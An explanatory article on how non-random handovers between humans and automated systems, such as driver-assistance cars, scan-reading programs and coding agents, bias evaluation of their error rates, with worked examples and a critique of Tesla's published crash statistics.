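# Non-random handover of control and the evaluation of human-supervised AI

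## What handover of control is and why it distorts measurement

In supervised automation, a system does a task while a person can take control, correct it or decide which cases it gets. For example, a car steers itself while the driver watches the road, a program reads medical scans alongside a radiologist, or a software agent writes code for a programmer. A handover is any transfer of control over a case, or part of one, between the person and the system. Handovers seldom happen at random, because control tends to pass when a case becomes difficult or risky. This makes it hard to compare the person's record of success and failure with the system's.

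A driver might switch on a system that steers, brakes and accelerates, and travel sixty kilometres on a motorway in clear weather without incident. She then takes the wheel where cones narrow the road to a single lane, and ten seconds later she hits a barrier hard enough to fire the airbag. The manufacturer counts a crash against the system only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before it, which is the rule in Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence page for regulatory approval in Europe. The manufacturer therefore records sixty kilometres of automated driving without a crash and a few hundred metres of manual driving with one.

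The records are accurate, but comparing the two rates doesn't show that the system drives better than the woman, because it drove on clear motorway and she drove through roadworks. The records also don't show how the system would have driven in the roadworks. It might have coped, or it might have hit the barrier sooner and harder.

### Takeover, deferral and delegation

Handovers differ in who starts them and who holds control afterwards. In a takeover, a person takes control from the automated system. In a deferral, the system gives control to the person. In delegation, the person chooses to give a case to the system.

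| | Driving | Medicine | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The driver grabs the wheel as the car drifts towards a cone | An anaesthetist stops an automatic drug pump and sets the dose by hand | A programmer halts a coding agent halfway and finishes the change herself |
| Deferral | The system sounds an alarm and gives back the steering when the lane markings run out | A scan-reading program passes an unclear image to a radiologist | The agent stops and asks the programmer to choose between two designs |
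| Delegation | The driver switches the system on after joining the motorway | A clinic sends routine screening scans to the program and keeps the rest for its doctors | A programmer gives the agent a small bug and keeps the security work |

This is a simplified version of a scheme by Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, which distinguishes six types of transition by who initiates it, who is in control after it, and whether it is optional or mandatory. An earlier framework, *A review and framework of Control Authority Transitions in automated driving*, used only the first two criteria and had four types. The third criterion matters for measurement because a driver who takes the wheel to enjoy a mountain road and one who does so to avoid a lorry may leave the same entry in the vehicle's log. Both may be recorded as a disengagement, which means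 that either the driver or the system switched the system off while it was in use.

The driving literature uses its terms inconsistently. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. "Take-over" originally meant the driver's response to a request from the car, which in the terms above is part of a deferral. Later papers used it for any return of control to the driver, for transitions in general, or as a synonym for "handover". A "take-over time" in a driving study may therefore not cover drivers who step in unasked. Machine-learning researchers use a clearer term, "deferring system", for a model that passes some of its predictions to human experts. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect of deferral on accuracy as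 a question that evaluators still overlook.

### Allocation: the parties get different cases

The case mix of a set is its proportions of easy and difficult cases. If two parties are equally skilled but one has an easier mix, their failure rates will differ, a distortion called allocation.

Tesla's mileage data show how much the mix of roads can differ between system and manual driving. In North America in 2025, highways made up 63% of the miles driven with FSD (Supervised), the company's driver-assistance system, but only 46% of the miles that people drove by hand in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking. Those manual drivers also crashed least on highways. On local access roads, they had airbag-level collisions nearly five times as often per mile as on highways. If all roads were pooled, the system would therefore have a lower collision rate even if it drove exactly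 as well as people do on each type of road.

Tesla compares collision rates within each class of road, which is a real improvement on pooling all roads. Yet it concedes that it cannot separate its fleet data by traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the scene, such as construction zones. It also concedes that these factors could influence when drivers engage the system, and that the results are not causal estimates. Tesla is less cautious on its public safety page, where it calls the comparison with its manually driven cars the "most direct and statistically valid" one because both sets of miles come from the same fleet and the same telemetry. Using the same fleet does remove many differences between vehicles and between sensors, but it does not correct for differences in driving conditions, such as roadworks. The vehicle-safety specialist Koopman calls this the "easy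 miles" problem in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. He gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes the system switch off and is also dangerous for human drivers.

Non-random handover can cause both selection bias and confounding. Selection bias arises when the process that puts cases into a record is connected with how those cases turn out, so the record no longer represents the cases the evaluator wants to know about. The sixty clear kilometres, for example, are a selected sample of that motorway. Confounding arises when a third factor influences both who handles a case and how it ends, so its effect is mistaken for the handler's. Roadworks, for example, prompt drivers to take the wheel and also make a crash more likely. In handover data, the two terms often describe the same fact, and which one applies depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how the system would do on all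 roads (selection bias) or whether the system or the driver does better on the same road (confounding).

Allocation can make the machine look worse rather than better. If a hospital sent only its ambiguous scans to a program and left the clear ones to doctors, the program would seem less accurate than the doctors.

### Interception: the supervisor prevents the failures

In another version of the drive, the woman takes the wheel because the car is heading for the first cone, and this time she steers through without touching anything. The system made an error, but crash statistics count only collisions, so the system's clean record is partly due to her. This is called interception, which means that a supervisor stops an automation error before it causes the outcome being counted.

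Tesla openly lists the driver's ability to take control among the factors behind its low collision rates. It argues that judging the system on its manoeuvres alone would mischaracterise a design that includes an attentive human. That is fair as a statement about car and driver together, but it also means that the collision rate measures their combined performance. We cannot tell from that rate alone how often the car would collide without the driver.

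Allocation and interception can each occur without the other. If a coin toss decided whether the system or the driver drove each stretch of road, the distortion from allocation would disappear, since both would face the same roads on average. Interception would remain, because the driver would still be watching while the system drove. If instead the system drove the easy roads and the driver slept whenever it was on, interception would disappear, but the system would still have the advantage of easier roads.

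A remedy for one distortion may leave the other in place. The AI Incident Database's *A Closer Inspection of Tesla’s Autopilot Safety Statistics* (2018), a reprinted blog post about an older Tesla system, defended counting every mile driven in a car that has the system, whether or not the system was on. It argued that manual miles in such cars include more curves, bad weather and poor lane markings, and that crashes after the driver gets control back should count against the system because the hand-off is part of its design. This rule would combine the woman's motorway and roadworks miles in one total, which would remove much of the allocation problem, but every crash she prevented would still improve that total.

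Real takeovers include both intercepted errors and hard cases that drivers switch to manual control before the system has a chance to fail. Interviews with 103 Tesla users in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (2023) found disengagements linked to dangerous behaviour by the system, such as steering into oncoming traffic, but also to reckless driving by others and to missing lane markings. A count of disengagements alone cannot distinguish a driver who corrects a swerve towards oncoming cars from one who takes the wheel on seeing faded lane markings.

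It would help to know what the system would have done if it had kept control. Evaluators can sometimes find this out when the system is a program that makes predictions. Palomba and colleagues distinguish the situation in which both the machine's and the human's predictions exist for a deferred case from the one in which only the human's does. Driving is nearly always like the second, worse situation, because after a takeover the evaluator can observe only the path the driver took.

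### Level 2 and driverless cars

SAE International, an engineering society, defines the six standard levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout of the SAE chart, puts the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the person is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and from Level 3 the person is not driving while the feature is engaged. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the US road-safety regulator, gives fuller definitions. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged". At Level 3 the driver may stop driving but must be ready to resume when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system does all the driving in certain circumstances without needing a human ready to take over, and a Level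 5 system does so everywhere.

For an evaluator, the important contrast is between Level 2 and driverless operation at Level 4. A driverless car has no one at the wheel to intercept its errors, so its crash record is much closer to a record of the automation, although allocation still affects it because the operator picks the streets. Headline figures from the two kinds of car are therefore not comparable. Koopman cites Waymo's claim of 79% fewer airbag crashes than a human benchmark, a factor of 4.8, next to Tesla's claim of a factor of 5.9. Even if both numbers were sound, and Koopman thinks Tesla's is not, only Tesla's would describe cars with drivers whose job is to prevent crashes.

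A system's SAE level is a poor guide to its ability. Tesla points out, citing the SAE standard, that a level expresses the design intention for a feature and divides responsibility between driver and system. So a car with a Level 2 system may or may not be able to drive unsupervised. SAE Update (2022) described Level 2 systems as usually operating in free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, but by 2025 Tesla's customers were driving more than 400 million miles a year on urban collector roads with a Level 2 system.

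A high SAE level does not guarantee that the record is unsupervised either. The regulator's order classifies a prototype by the level it will have when mature, whether or not a safety operator is on board. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was an autonomous vehicle in this sense, but it had a safety driver whose task was to monitor it and take over in an emergency, so data from such tests are supervised. Drivers who are required to monitor may also fail to do so. The scheme of Lu and colleagues describes what the driver and automation are actually doing, so two people in identical cars can be in different states if one monitors permanently and the other does not. The amount of interception then differs between them, even though the SAE level is the same.

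### What the designers left over

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers divide work unevenly between people and machines. She wrote mainly about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. A designer who considers the operator unreliable tries to eliminate the operator, she argued, but still leaves that person the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate". A plant might, for example, use automatic control for normal running and manual control for start-up and abnormal conditions. The operator is left with what she called an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) still gives this as one of her two central ironies. The other is that a more advanced control system makes the human contribution more crucial.

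Bainbridge was writing about design, but her observation also affects how the records should be interpreted. Even if drivers are not timid and doctors are not choosy, tasks are not divided randomly between the operator and the machine. The decision about what to automate leaves the operator with the tasks that were hardest to specify, so the operator's record is made up of those tasks.

Her other, less obvious point is that automation can make the hard part of the job harder. Manual skills fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from the automatics has minimal information, and usually something has already gone wrong. The woman at the roadworks is likewise in a different position from one who has driven the whole sixty kilometres herself.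 If her crash rate after handovers is high, some of that may come from the roadworks and some from having been a passenger until a moment ago. Comparing her only with other people at roadworks would account for the roadworks but not for the effect of having just been a passenger.

Bainbridge also doubted that people can supervise well. Citing vigilance studies, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Interception therefore depends on the supervisor's state, and probably on how long the system has gone without trouble, so an evaluator cannot measure it once and add it back as a fixed quantity.

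### Automation bias is a different problem

That last point is close to automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows its wrong directions. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* links automation bias with complacency, inattention and skill atrophy as problems for a person who receives control from a machine.

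Unlike these faults in how people perform, the distortions of allocation and interception are faults in what an evaluator infers from a record, and they would exist even if the supervisor had perfect judgement. Such a supervisor makes the interception distortion worse, because she catches every dangerous error and the system has no crashes on record however badly it drives. A supervisor with automation bias lets errors through, so people get hurt and the crash count moves closer to what the system would produce alone.

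Over-trust can also change the allocation, because people who overrate a system give it work it was not built to handle. Two fleets with identical software can therefore have different crash rates only because one has more trusting drivers.

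## How people and machines divide the cases

To judge how far handovers have distorted a record, an evaluator must first find out what triggers them. The user manual describes only the rule the designers intended. The actual rule also depends on how drivers, doctors and programmers use the system, and it can change after a software update or a single frightening incident.

### Limits on where the system can operate

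Some cases never reach the machine because it will not switch on for them. Manufacturers design a driving system for certain roads, speeds and weather, which engineers call its operational design domain. In some cars the software enforces part of this domain. Slides from SAE International describe the 2021 version of Super Cruise, Cadillac's Level 2 system, as allowing hands-free driving on compatible GPS-defined roads. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, cites a study of Cadillac drivers in which 99% of Super Cruise use was on freeways. An evaluator can learn almost nothing from such data about Super Cruise in a town centre, because the data lack overlap, the condition that the person and the machine each sometimes handle every kind of case.

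Other limits are only advice. For years, drivers were advised to use Tesla's Autopilot only on freeways, yet 7% of the Autopilot distance in the data Goodall used was on roads with speed limits below 55 mph. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* also refers to studies and videos of people using Autopilot off the highway and in bad weather. An evaluator who treated the advice as a binding limit would wrongly assume that the Autopilot record includes no driving on city streets or in storms.

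### What people choose in advance

Within those limits, people decide which cases to delegate. The road data in Goodall come from a 2018 study of 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more made up 93% of the distance driven on Autopilot but 30% of the distance driven by hand. By 2025, Tesla's newer system also handled city streets, and the gap between the highway shares of assisted and manual driving in the company's mileage was much narrower. A division of cases measured with one generation of software may therefore not hold for the next.

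Drivers also choose when to use automation within a single class of road. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, lent cars with Level 2 systems to 30 commuters for six to eight weeks and filmed them on interstates around the Salt Lake Valley. They encouraged the drivers to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable, and individual use ranged from 25% to 99% of the time. For each stretch of driving, the researchers counted poor conditions such as slow traffic, rain, roadworks and emergency vehicles. Automation use fell as the count rose from none to one to two or more. Bad weather could have forced the systems off, but the researchers rarely saw this happen, so the decline seems to have been mostly the drivers' choice. Comparing automated with manual driving on these interstates alone would therefore still mean comparing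 easier stretches with harder ones.

In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) removed differences in route by having 29 people drive the same simulated route six times. The drivers could freely switch on or off adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead. They kept it on for less of the time in the more complex conditions, which had heavier traffic and, at the highest level, roadworks.

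### Takeover while the system is working

At low levels of automation, drivers take control much more often than the system gives it back, according to *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024). Logs seldom show the drivers' reasons, so for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation*, Nordhoff and de Winter recruited 103 Tesla users through online communities and interviewed them over Zoom. Most of these drivers (82%) had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early version of FSD (Supervised). The interviews covered whether and why the drivers switched the system off, and in which situations it switched itself off. One of the researchers sorted the answers into categories, each mentioned at least five times.

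Many drivers took over because they expected a failure. One described turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic. The driver was "just not willing to find out" whether the car would accelerate through the gap in time, and pressed the accelerator. Others switched the system off in snow or heavy traffic. In bad weather the system sometimes switched itself off first, because snow or water had covered its cameras. Nordhoff and de Winter point out that some of the drivers' takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done.

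Some takeovers had more to do with other people than with danger. One driver switched the system off near a woman with a dog, thinking the car would probably not hit them but might make an embarrassingly bad turn. Drivers also took over when the car was slow to move at a junction with traffic waiting behind, and some left the system off because their spouse refused to ride with it on. Others drove themselves because they were late or enjoyed driving.

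Failures also changed when and where drivers used the system. One driver stopped using it for about a month after the car braked from 80 to about 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather for no visible reason. Another tested every update on the same roads and avoided any section where the new version did something really bad several times. If many drivers behave like this, the system's record will improve even if the software doesn't change, because people will stop using it where it fails.

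The interviews show that these reasons exist but not how common each one is. The drivers were early adopters, 91% of them men, and they were describing their own behaviour from memory. Recordings from cars can partly show how common the reasons are. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, each with video and vehicle data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after. To study takeovers in which the driver stayed in the same lane and kept going, they removed turns, lane changes, stops at lights and events they could not interpret. This left 6,206 takeovers, about 38%, so most of the original takeovers were either planned manoeuvres or unclear.

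Wang and Zhou then tested whether drivers step in when the automation brakes less than a person would. They measured looming, which is the speed at which a car is closing on the one ahead divided by the gap between them. A car closing at 5 metres per second on another 50 metres away has a looming value of 0.1 per second. The researchers fitted a model to the way drivers braked after takeovers, then ran it over one-second stretches of automated driving to see how a person might have handled them. They defined excess looming as the amount by which the real car's looming exceeded the modelled driver's. The odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming.

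This is good evidence that takeovers cluster where the automation differs from a human driver, even after allowing for how urgent the situation already was. It is weaker evidence that those takeovers prevented crashes, because the model was trained on people who had just taken control and may have braked harder than usual. Adding excess looming also improved the prediction of disengagements only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

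Seeing Machines' *Takeover Context Matters* (2026), which summarizes a study of Super Cruise and Autopilot drivers, reports a similar mixture. The most common takeovers involved no large change in speed or steering. Braking takeovers at highway speed often came before an exit or another foreseeable slow stretch. Takeovers with strong acceleration, evasive steering or a swerve to the right mostly followed system behavior the driver did not want, such as hard braking behind a slow car. The right swerves occurred only with Autopilot, perhaps because Super Cruise was confined to highways. The sample was small and all male, so the categories are more useful than their frequencies.

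### Discretionary and mandatory takeovers

Researchers often divide takeovers by whether the driver had a choice. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) calls a takeover mandatory when the system requests it, for example because a broken-down car blocks the lane, and discretionary when the driver decides to resume control, perhaps for comfort. The experiment recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people. Participants with more experience of automated vehicles found discretionary takeovers less demanding, but experience made no significant difference for mandatory ones.

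This division is flawed because it ties necessity to who starts the handover. Adaptive cruise control reacts to the vehicle in front but not to crossing traffic at a give-way line, as *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* explains. The driver has to brake there even though no alarm sounds. Ansar and Farooq acknowledge such cases but leave them out of their experiment. An evaluator needs to include them, because a necessary takeover that the driver starts is the kind that hides a failure. Lu and colleagues' scheme suits this purpose better because it records separately who starts a takeover and whether it is necessary.

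Optional transfers of control are also routine. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* gives the example of a driver who wants to change lane on a motorway. Halin and colleagues describe an earlier road study that found drivers often switched between levels of automation because the system did not match their expectations or preferences, not necessarily to reduce an immediate risk.

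### Deferral when confidence is low

Programs that classify or predict can use a much more explicit rule. Suppose a program reads chest scans and reports the probability that each one shows disease. Its confidence is the probability of the more likely answer, so a scan with a 3% chance of disease gets the answer "healthy" with 97% confidence. The hospital sets a confidence threshold, accepts the program's answer for scans that reach it, and sends the rest to a radiologist.

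The threshold sets a trade-off between the share of cases the program keeps and its error rate on them. In this invented example, the program would make 90 errors if it read all 1,000 scans.

| Confidence threshold | Scans the program keeps | Its errors on them | Error rate on kept scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% |
| 80% | 850 | 42 | 4.9% |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% |

The program is the same in every row. Its all-case error rate, the rate it would have if it handled every scan, stays at 9%, while its error rate on the scans it keeps falls to 2% as the hospital raises the threshold. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 2%. At that threshold, the radiologist receives the 400 scans on which the program would have made its other 78 errors, and these scans may well be harder for people too.

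How well this division works depends on how good the confidence score is. Confidence is calibrated if the program is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Even a calibrated program makes some errors with high confidence, such as the 12 in the last row, and no radiologist sees those scans. If nobody reviews the scans that the program keeps, its errors on them stay in the record, so interception has no effect on that part of the record. The distortion from allocation can still be very large.

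### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold does not account for the person who receives the case. Some scans confuse the radiologist more than the program, and sending her those makes the results worse. A method called learning to defer trains the routing rule on the human's errors as well as the machine's.

For a given case, let M be the probability that the machine is wrong and H the probability that the human is wrong. Let c be the loss from using the human's time, measured in errors, so that c = 0.01 means one consultation counts as much as a hundredth of an error. The expected loss is M if the machine keeps the case and H + c if it defers to the human, so the best rule is to defer when M is greater than H + c.

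Suppose c is 0.01 and the program reads two scans. The first is blurred, and the program's confidence is 70%, so M is 0.30. The radiologist would misread 40% of such images, so the expected loss from deferring is 0.41, and the program should keep the scan despite its low confidence. On the second scan, the program's confidence is 96%, so M is 0.04. Radiologists misread the pattern in this scan only 0.5% of the time, so the expected loss from deferring is 0.015, and the scan should go to the radiologist. A 95% confidence threshold would have deferred the first scan and kept the second, which is the wrong decision in both cases.

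The two rules agree if the human is equally reliable on every case. With H fixed at 0.04 and c at 0.01, the formula has the program defer whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%, which is the same as the 95% threshold.

To train the routing rule, developers need cases with the correct answer, the program's answer and the human's answer. They may train only the rule, or train it together with the program. Joint training does not penalize the program's mistakes on deferred cases, so the program can end up good at the cases it keeps and poor at the rest. Its results on kept cases would then be an especially bad guide to how it would perform if it handled every case alone.

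Learned routing gives the machine the cases on which it has an advantage over a particular group of people. These are not always easy cases, and some are hard for everyone. If the hospital hires different radiologists, or the same ones become overworked, the H in the formula changes and the old rule may no longer be the best.

### Shut-off because the person is inattentive

A driving system may also give control back because of the driver's state. Super Cruise uses a camera pointed at the driver's face and escalating alerts, according to SAE International. The Tesla drivers in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* described similar alerts to take over after they had failed to nudge the steering wheel. They said they then couldn't switch the system on again until they had parked. Some said this happened while they were paying attention, for example because sunglasses hid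 their eyes from the camera. Others lost use of the system for driving too fast. These accounts concern older software, so an evaluator should check the current rule before using them.

This rule puts an inattentive driver in charge of the car. If a crash follows, it may enter the manual record even though the inattention began during automated driving. *Adaptive automation* contrasts such forced manual driving with backup automation, which switches on when a person driving by hand becomes distracted. Backup automation puts the distracted moments in the system's record instead. Two manufacturers with equally good software and equally distracted customers could therefore publish quite different crash rates.

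The amount of inattention may also change over time. In the study by Cooper and colleagues, system warnings became more frequent over the weeks among the commuters who received any.

### When riskier cases go to the machine

So far people have mostly kept the harder driving for themselves, but they may also delegate more when they are tired, impaired or overloaded. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*, surveyed 628 users of partial automation. Of these, 76% agreed that they switched it off when they did not trust it, but only 22% agreed that they did so when they noticed they were becoming sleepy, and 62% disagreed. A good deal of automated driving may therefore have a drowsy supervisor. This reverse selection makes the system's record look worse than it would with alert drivers, and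 a drowsy person will also catch fewer errors.

Whether tired drivers use automation depends on the system. Several FSD Beta users told Nordhoff and de Winter that they switched it off when tired, because supervising it took more effort than driving. Tired drivers may be more likely to use a system that is relaxing to supervise.

Cooper and colleagues saw more yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding when the commuters chose automation than when they chose to drive by hand. On one randomly selected day each week the drivers had to leave the automation off, and fatigue on those days did not differ significantly from fatigue with the automation on. Perhaps people switch it on when they are already tired, or on dull stretches that would tire anyone. But the evidence is thin, because fatigue on the random days did not differ significantly from fatigue during freely chosen manual driving either.

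The evidence that mental overload leads people to delegate is weaker. In the simulator study by Halin and colleagues, participants added two-digit numbers aloud during half of their drives, and this had no significant effect on their use of cruise control. The drives lasted about eight minutes and the sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Outside driving, a hospital short of radiologists at night could let a program read every scan, including the emergencies. Difficult work would then go to the machine because of overload, whatever the staff preferred.

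Some handovers have nothing to do with difficulty. One of the Tesla drivers lost use of the system on an empty freeway in the middle of the night for no reason the driver could find. Such glitches are useful to an evaluator because they come closer than most handovers to a random assignment of control. When drivers choose to take over, their reason can be unrelated to risk and still skew the record. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, 68% said they switched the system off when driving was fun. If they have the most fun on winding mountain roads, those roads will be overrepresented in the record of manual driving.

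### Drawing up a handover map

A handover map sets out the rules in force for one system over one period. The evaluator can build it from software settings, logs, video and interviews, and should answer these questions separately for each way in which control can pass:

1. Who starts the handover? It may be the person, the system or someone outside the case, such as a manager who decides which clinics use the program. The map should also note whether the situation required the handover, since a driver can be forced to act without any request from the car.
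2. What can that party see? A radiologist may know a patient's history when the program has only the image. If she uses the history to choose which scans to read herself, and the hospital keeps no record of it, an adjustment based on the images will miss part of the difference between her cases and the program's.
3. When does control pass? A choice made before the case begins affects only allocation. A takeover during the case may also intercept an error. If a doctor overrules a finished report, the program's own answer still exists and the evaluator can check it.
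4. Which cases never reach one of the parties? For Super Cruise these include most town streets, and for the radiologist they are the scans above the threshold. The existing records can't support a comparison on such cases, however many of them there are.
5. When did the rule last change? New software, a different threshold, new staff or a well-publicised crash can each divide the records into periods that the evaluator should not pool.

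## Choosing the quantity to measure and calculating the bias

An evaluator who knows how a person and a machine divide their cases still has to choose which error rate to calculate. Several error rates can be accurate for the same cases yet support opposite decisions.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to read, 800 easy and 200 hard. A program misreads 1% of the easy scans and 20% of the hard ones. The radiologist misreads 0.5% and 10%, half the program's error rate on both kinds. The program keeps 760 easy scans and 20 hard ones, and the radiologist reads the rest.

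| | Easy scans | Hard scans | Expected errors | Recorded error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 760 | 20 | 7.6 + 4 = 11.6 | 1.49% |
| Radiologist | 40 | 180 | 0.2 + 18 = 18.2 | 8.27% |
| Together | 800 | 200 | 11.6 + 18.2 = 29.8 | 2.98% |

The error counts are averages over many batches like this one, so they can be fractions. If the program and the radiologist had each read all 1,000 scans, the program would have made 48 errors and the radiologist 24. She does better on every kind of scan, yet her recorded error rate is more than five times the program's because she gets most of the hard ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

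### Five quantities and the decisions they serve

| Quantity | In the example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Automation error rate on the cases it keeps | 1.49% | How closely to check the program's output under the present division of work |
| Automation all-case error rate | 4.8% | Whether the program could work without the radiologist |
| Human all-case error rate | 2.4% | Whether the radiologist could work without the program |
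| Team error rate | 2.98% | Whether the present arrangement is safe enough to continue |
| Effect of making automation available | +0.58 points | Whether to introduce the program at all |

The program's error rate on the scans it keeps is usually the easiest to obtain. A hospital can use it to decide how many of the program's finished reports a second reader should check, because it covers exactly those reports. It is the wrong rate for deciding whether to do without the radiologist, since the program would then also have to read the 220 scans that now go to her.

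Her own recorded rate, 8.27%, isn't in the table. It describes how she does on the scans she currently gets, which may help in planning second readings of them. Using it to judge her skill would penalise her for taking the hard scans.

The effect of making automation available is the team error rate minus the error rate the hospital would have had without the program. Here that is 2.98% minus 2.4%, or about six more misread scans in every 1,000. The team makes fewer errors than the program alone but more than the radiologist alone. A hospital with a long backlog might still accept the extra errors, because the radiologist now reads 220 scans instead of 1,000.

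That subtraction assumes she reads equally well with and without the program. She might take more care with a lighter load. The team would match her solo record if her errors on the 220 scans fell from 18.2 to 12.4, an error rate of 5.6%. She could also get worse through lack of practice, which was Bainbridge's worry about operators who only watch. So the hospital needs her all-case rate from a period or place without the program.

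The choice of quantity matters just as much in driving, where a case can be a mile and an error can be a crash. Tesla told European regulators that cars using FSD (Supervised) travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver. Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reports that traffic-safety researchers object that this figure assumes every vehicle on US roads is replaced by a Tesla with the system, each at least seven times safer than the car it replaced. Estimating the effect of making the system available would instead require comparing similar drivers in similar cars, some with the option of using it and some without.

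Koopman similarly points out that the result depends on the baseline. In the figures he examined, Teslas with the system on went 8.9 million miles per severe collision, against 1.5 million for the average US vehicle, which gives the factor of 5.9. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features went 5 million miles, which reduces the factor to 1.8. Only the second comparison is relevant to whether switching the system on makes a Tesla safer, and Koopman doubts even that one because the miles differ in difficulty.

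An error also has to mean the same thing for both parties. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal criticise Tesla for comparing airbag crashes in its own cars with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The towing data include many milder crashes. Tesla says that, of three federal sources it considered, the towing data came closest to its own definition of a major collision. The senators answer this kind of defence by noting that the federal data have a separate airbag category. They also note that NHTSA doesn't require manufacturers to report how far their vehicles travel, so outsiders can't turn the regulator's crash counts into rates.

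### Whether driver and software count as one system

Tesla argues that the team is the right unit to judge. In its evidence for European approval, Tesla describes several layers of protection, including the software's driving, driver monitoring, limits on what the system will do in a given context, driver education and on-screen warnings. Tesla therefore considers safety "not contingent on flawless performance" by the software. The SAE definitions support this argument up to a point, since Level 2 software without a driver is not the product Tesla is asking regulators to approve.

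For a regulator deciding whether to allow a supervised car on the road, the argument is sound, because a pedestrian benefits equally whether the driver or the software prevents a crash. But Tesla's headline figures don't measure the driver and software as a team. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles with the system on, over twelve months in North America. That is about one per 6 million miles, against one per 2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla sorts miles by who was driving, so when an owner switches the system off to drive through roadworks, those miles count towards the manual baseline. The hospital equivalent would be to call the radiologist and the program a single system and then quote 1.49%, which leaves out 18.2 of the system's 29.8 errors.

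The 6-million-mile figure measures supervised driving on the stretches where people chose to use the system, so it is useful to someone who plans to use the system in the same places with the same care. It does not measure the automation's own error rate on those stretches, because drivers prevented some of its crashes.

A result for a human-AI team holds only for that team. Tesla asks European regulators to let its cars start manoeuvres by themselves regardless of the driver state their monitoring system detects. As part of its evidence, it cites 513 million North American lane changes, of which only 2.5% came within seven seconds after a monitoring warning. Tesla notes that those cars had the North American monitoring system. If European cars warn drivers at different moments, or European drivers respond differently, the team will be different even if the software is the same.

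The supervisors may differ too. Tesla's engineering fleet covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system's performance. Those cars had trained safety drivers, who probably intervene earlier than most owners. The distance is also too short to show much about severe crashes. For manual driving in North America, Tesla gives rates from 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways to 1.0 on local access roads. At those rates, ordinary drivers would average fewer than one major collision over 793,000 miles.

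Critics reply that a team result cannot show what the software would do alone, and the hospital's figures support this. Suppose the hospital replaces its program with one that performs identically on the 780 scans it keeps but would misread all of the other 220. The team's results stay the same, with an error rate of 2.98%, because the radiologist still reads those 220 scans, but the program's all-case error rate rises from 4.8% to 23.2%.

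Waymo makes a similar argument about engineering in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which draws on its driverless record. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, quotes Waymo's view that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is "a false summit", and takes this to mean that no number of supervised miles can replicate what a system learns without a human backup. Waymo sells the rival approach, so its advice on building driverless cars deserves some suspicion. The measurement problem would remain even if Waymo were wrong about the engineering.

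The distinction matters because people use supervised figures to support claims about driverless cars. According to the senators' letter, Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly said, after the company launched its robotaxi service in Austin, that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver. The Next Web points out that Tesla's miles-per-crash figure describes supervised driving, and puts the crash rate of the Austin robotaxis at about four times the human average. This comparison is rough because robotaxis work on city streets, where there are more crashes per mile than on highways.

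### Deriving the bias from allocation

In the example, the program's recorded error rate is 3.31 points lower than its all-case rate. A short formula accounts for this gap. Let *s* be the share of cases that the automation hands over, *K* its error rate on the cases it keeps, and *G* the error rate it would have had on the cases it gives up. Its all-case error rate *A* is the average of *K* and *G*, weighted by the share of cases in each group:

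*A* = (1 − *s*) × *K* + *s* × *G*

Subtracting *K* from both sides gives the bias:

*A* − *K* = *s* × (*G* − *K*)

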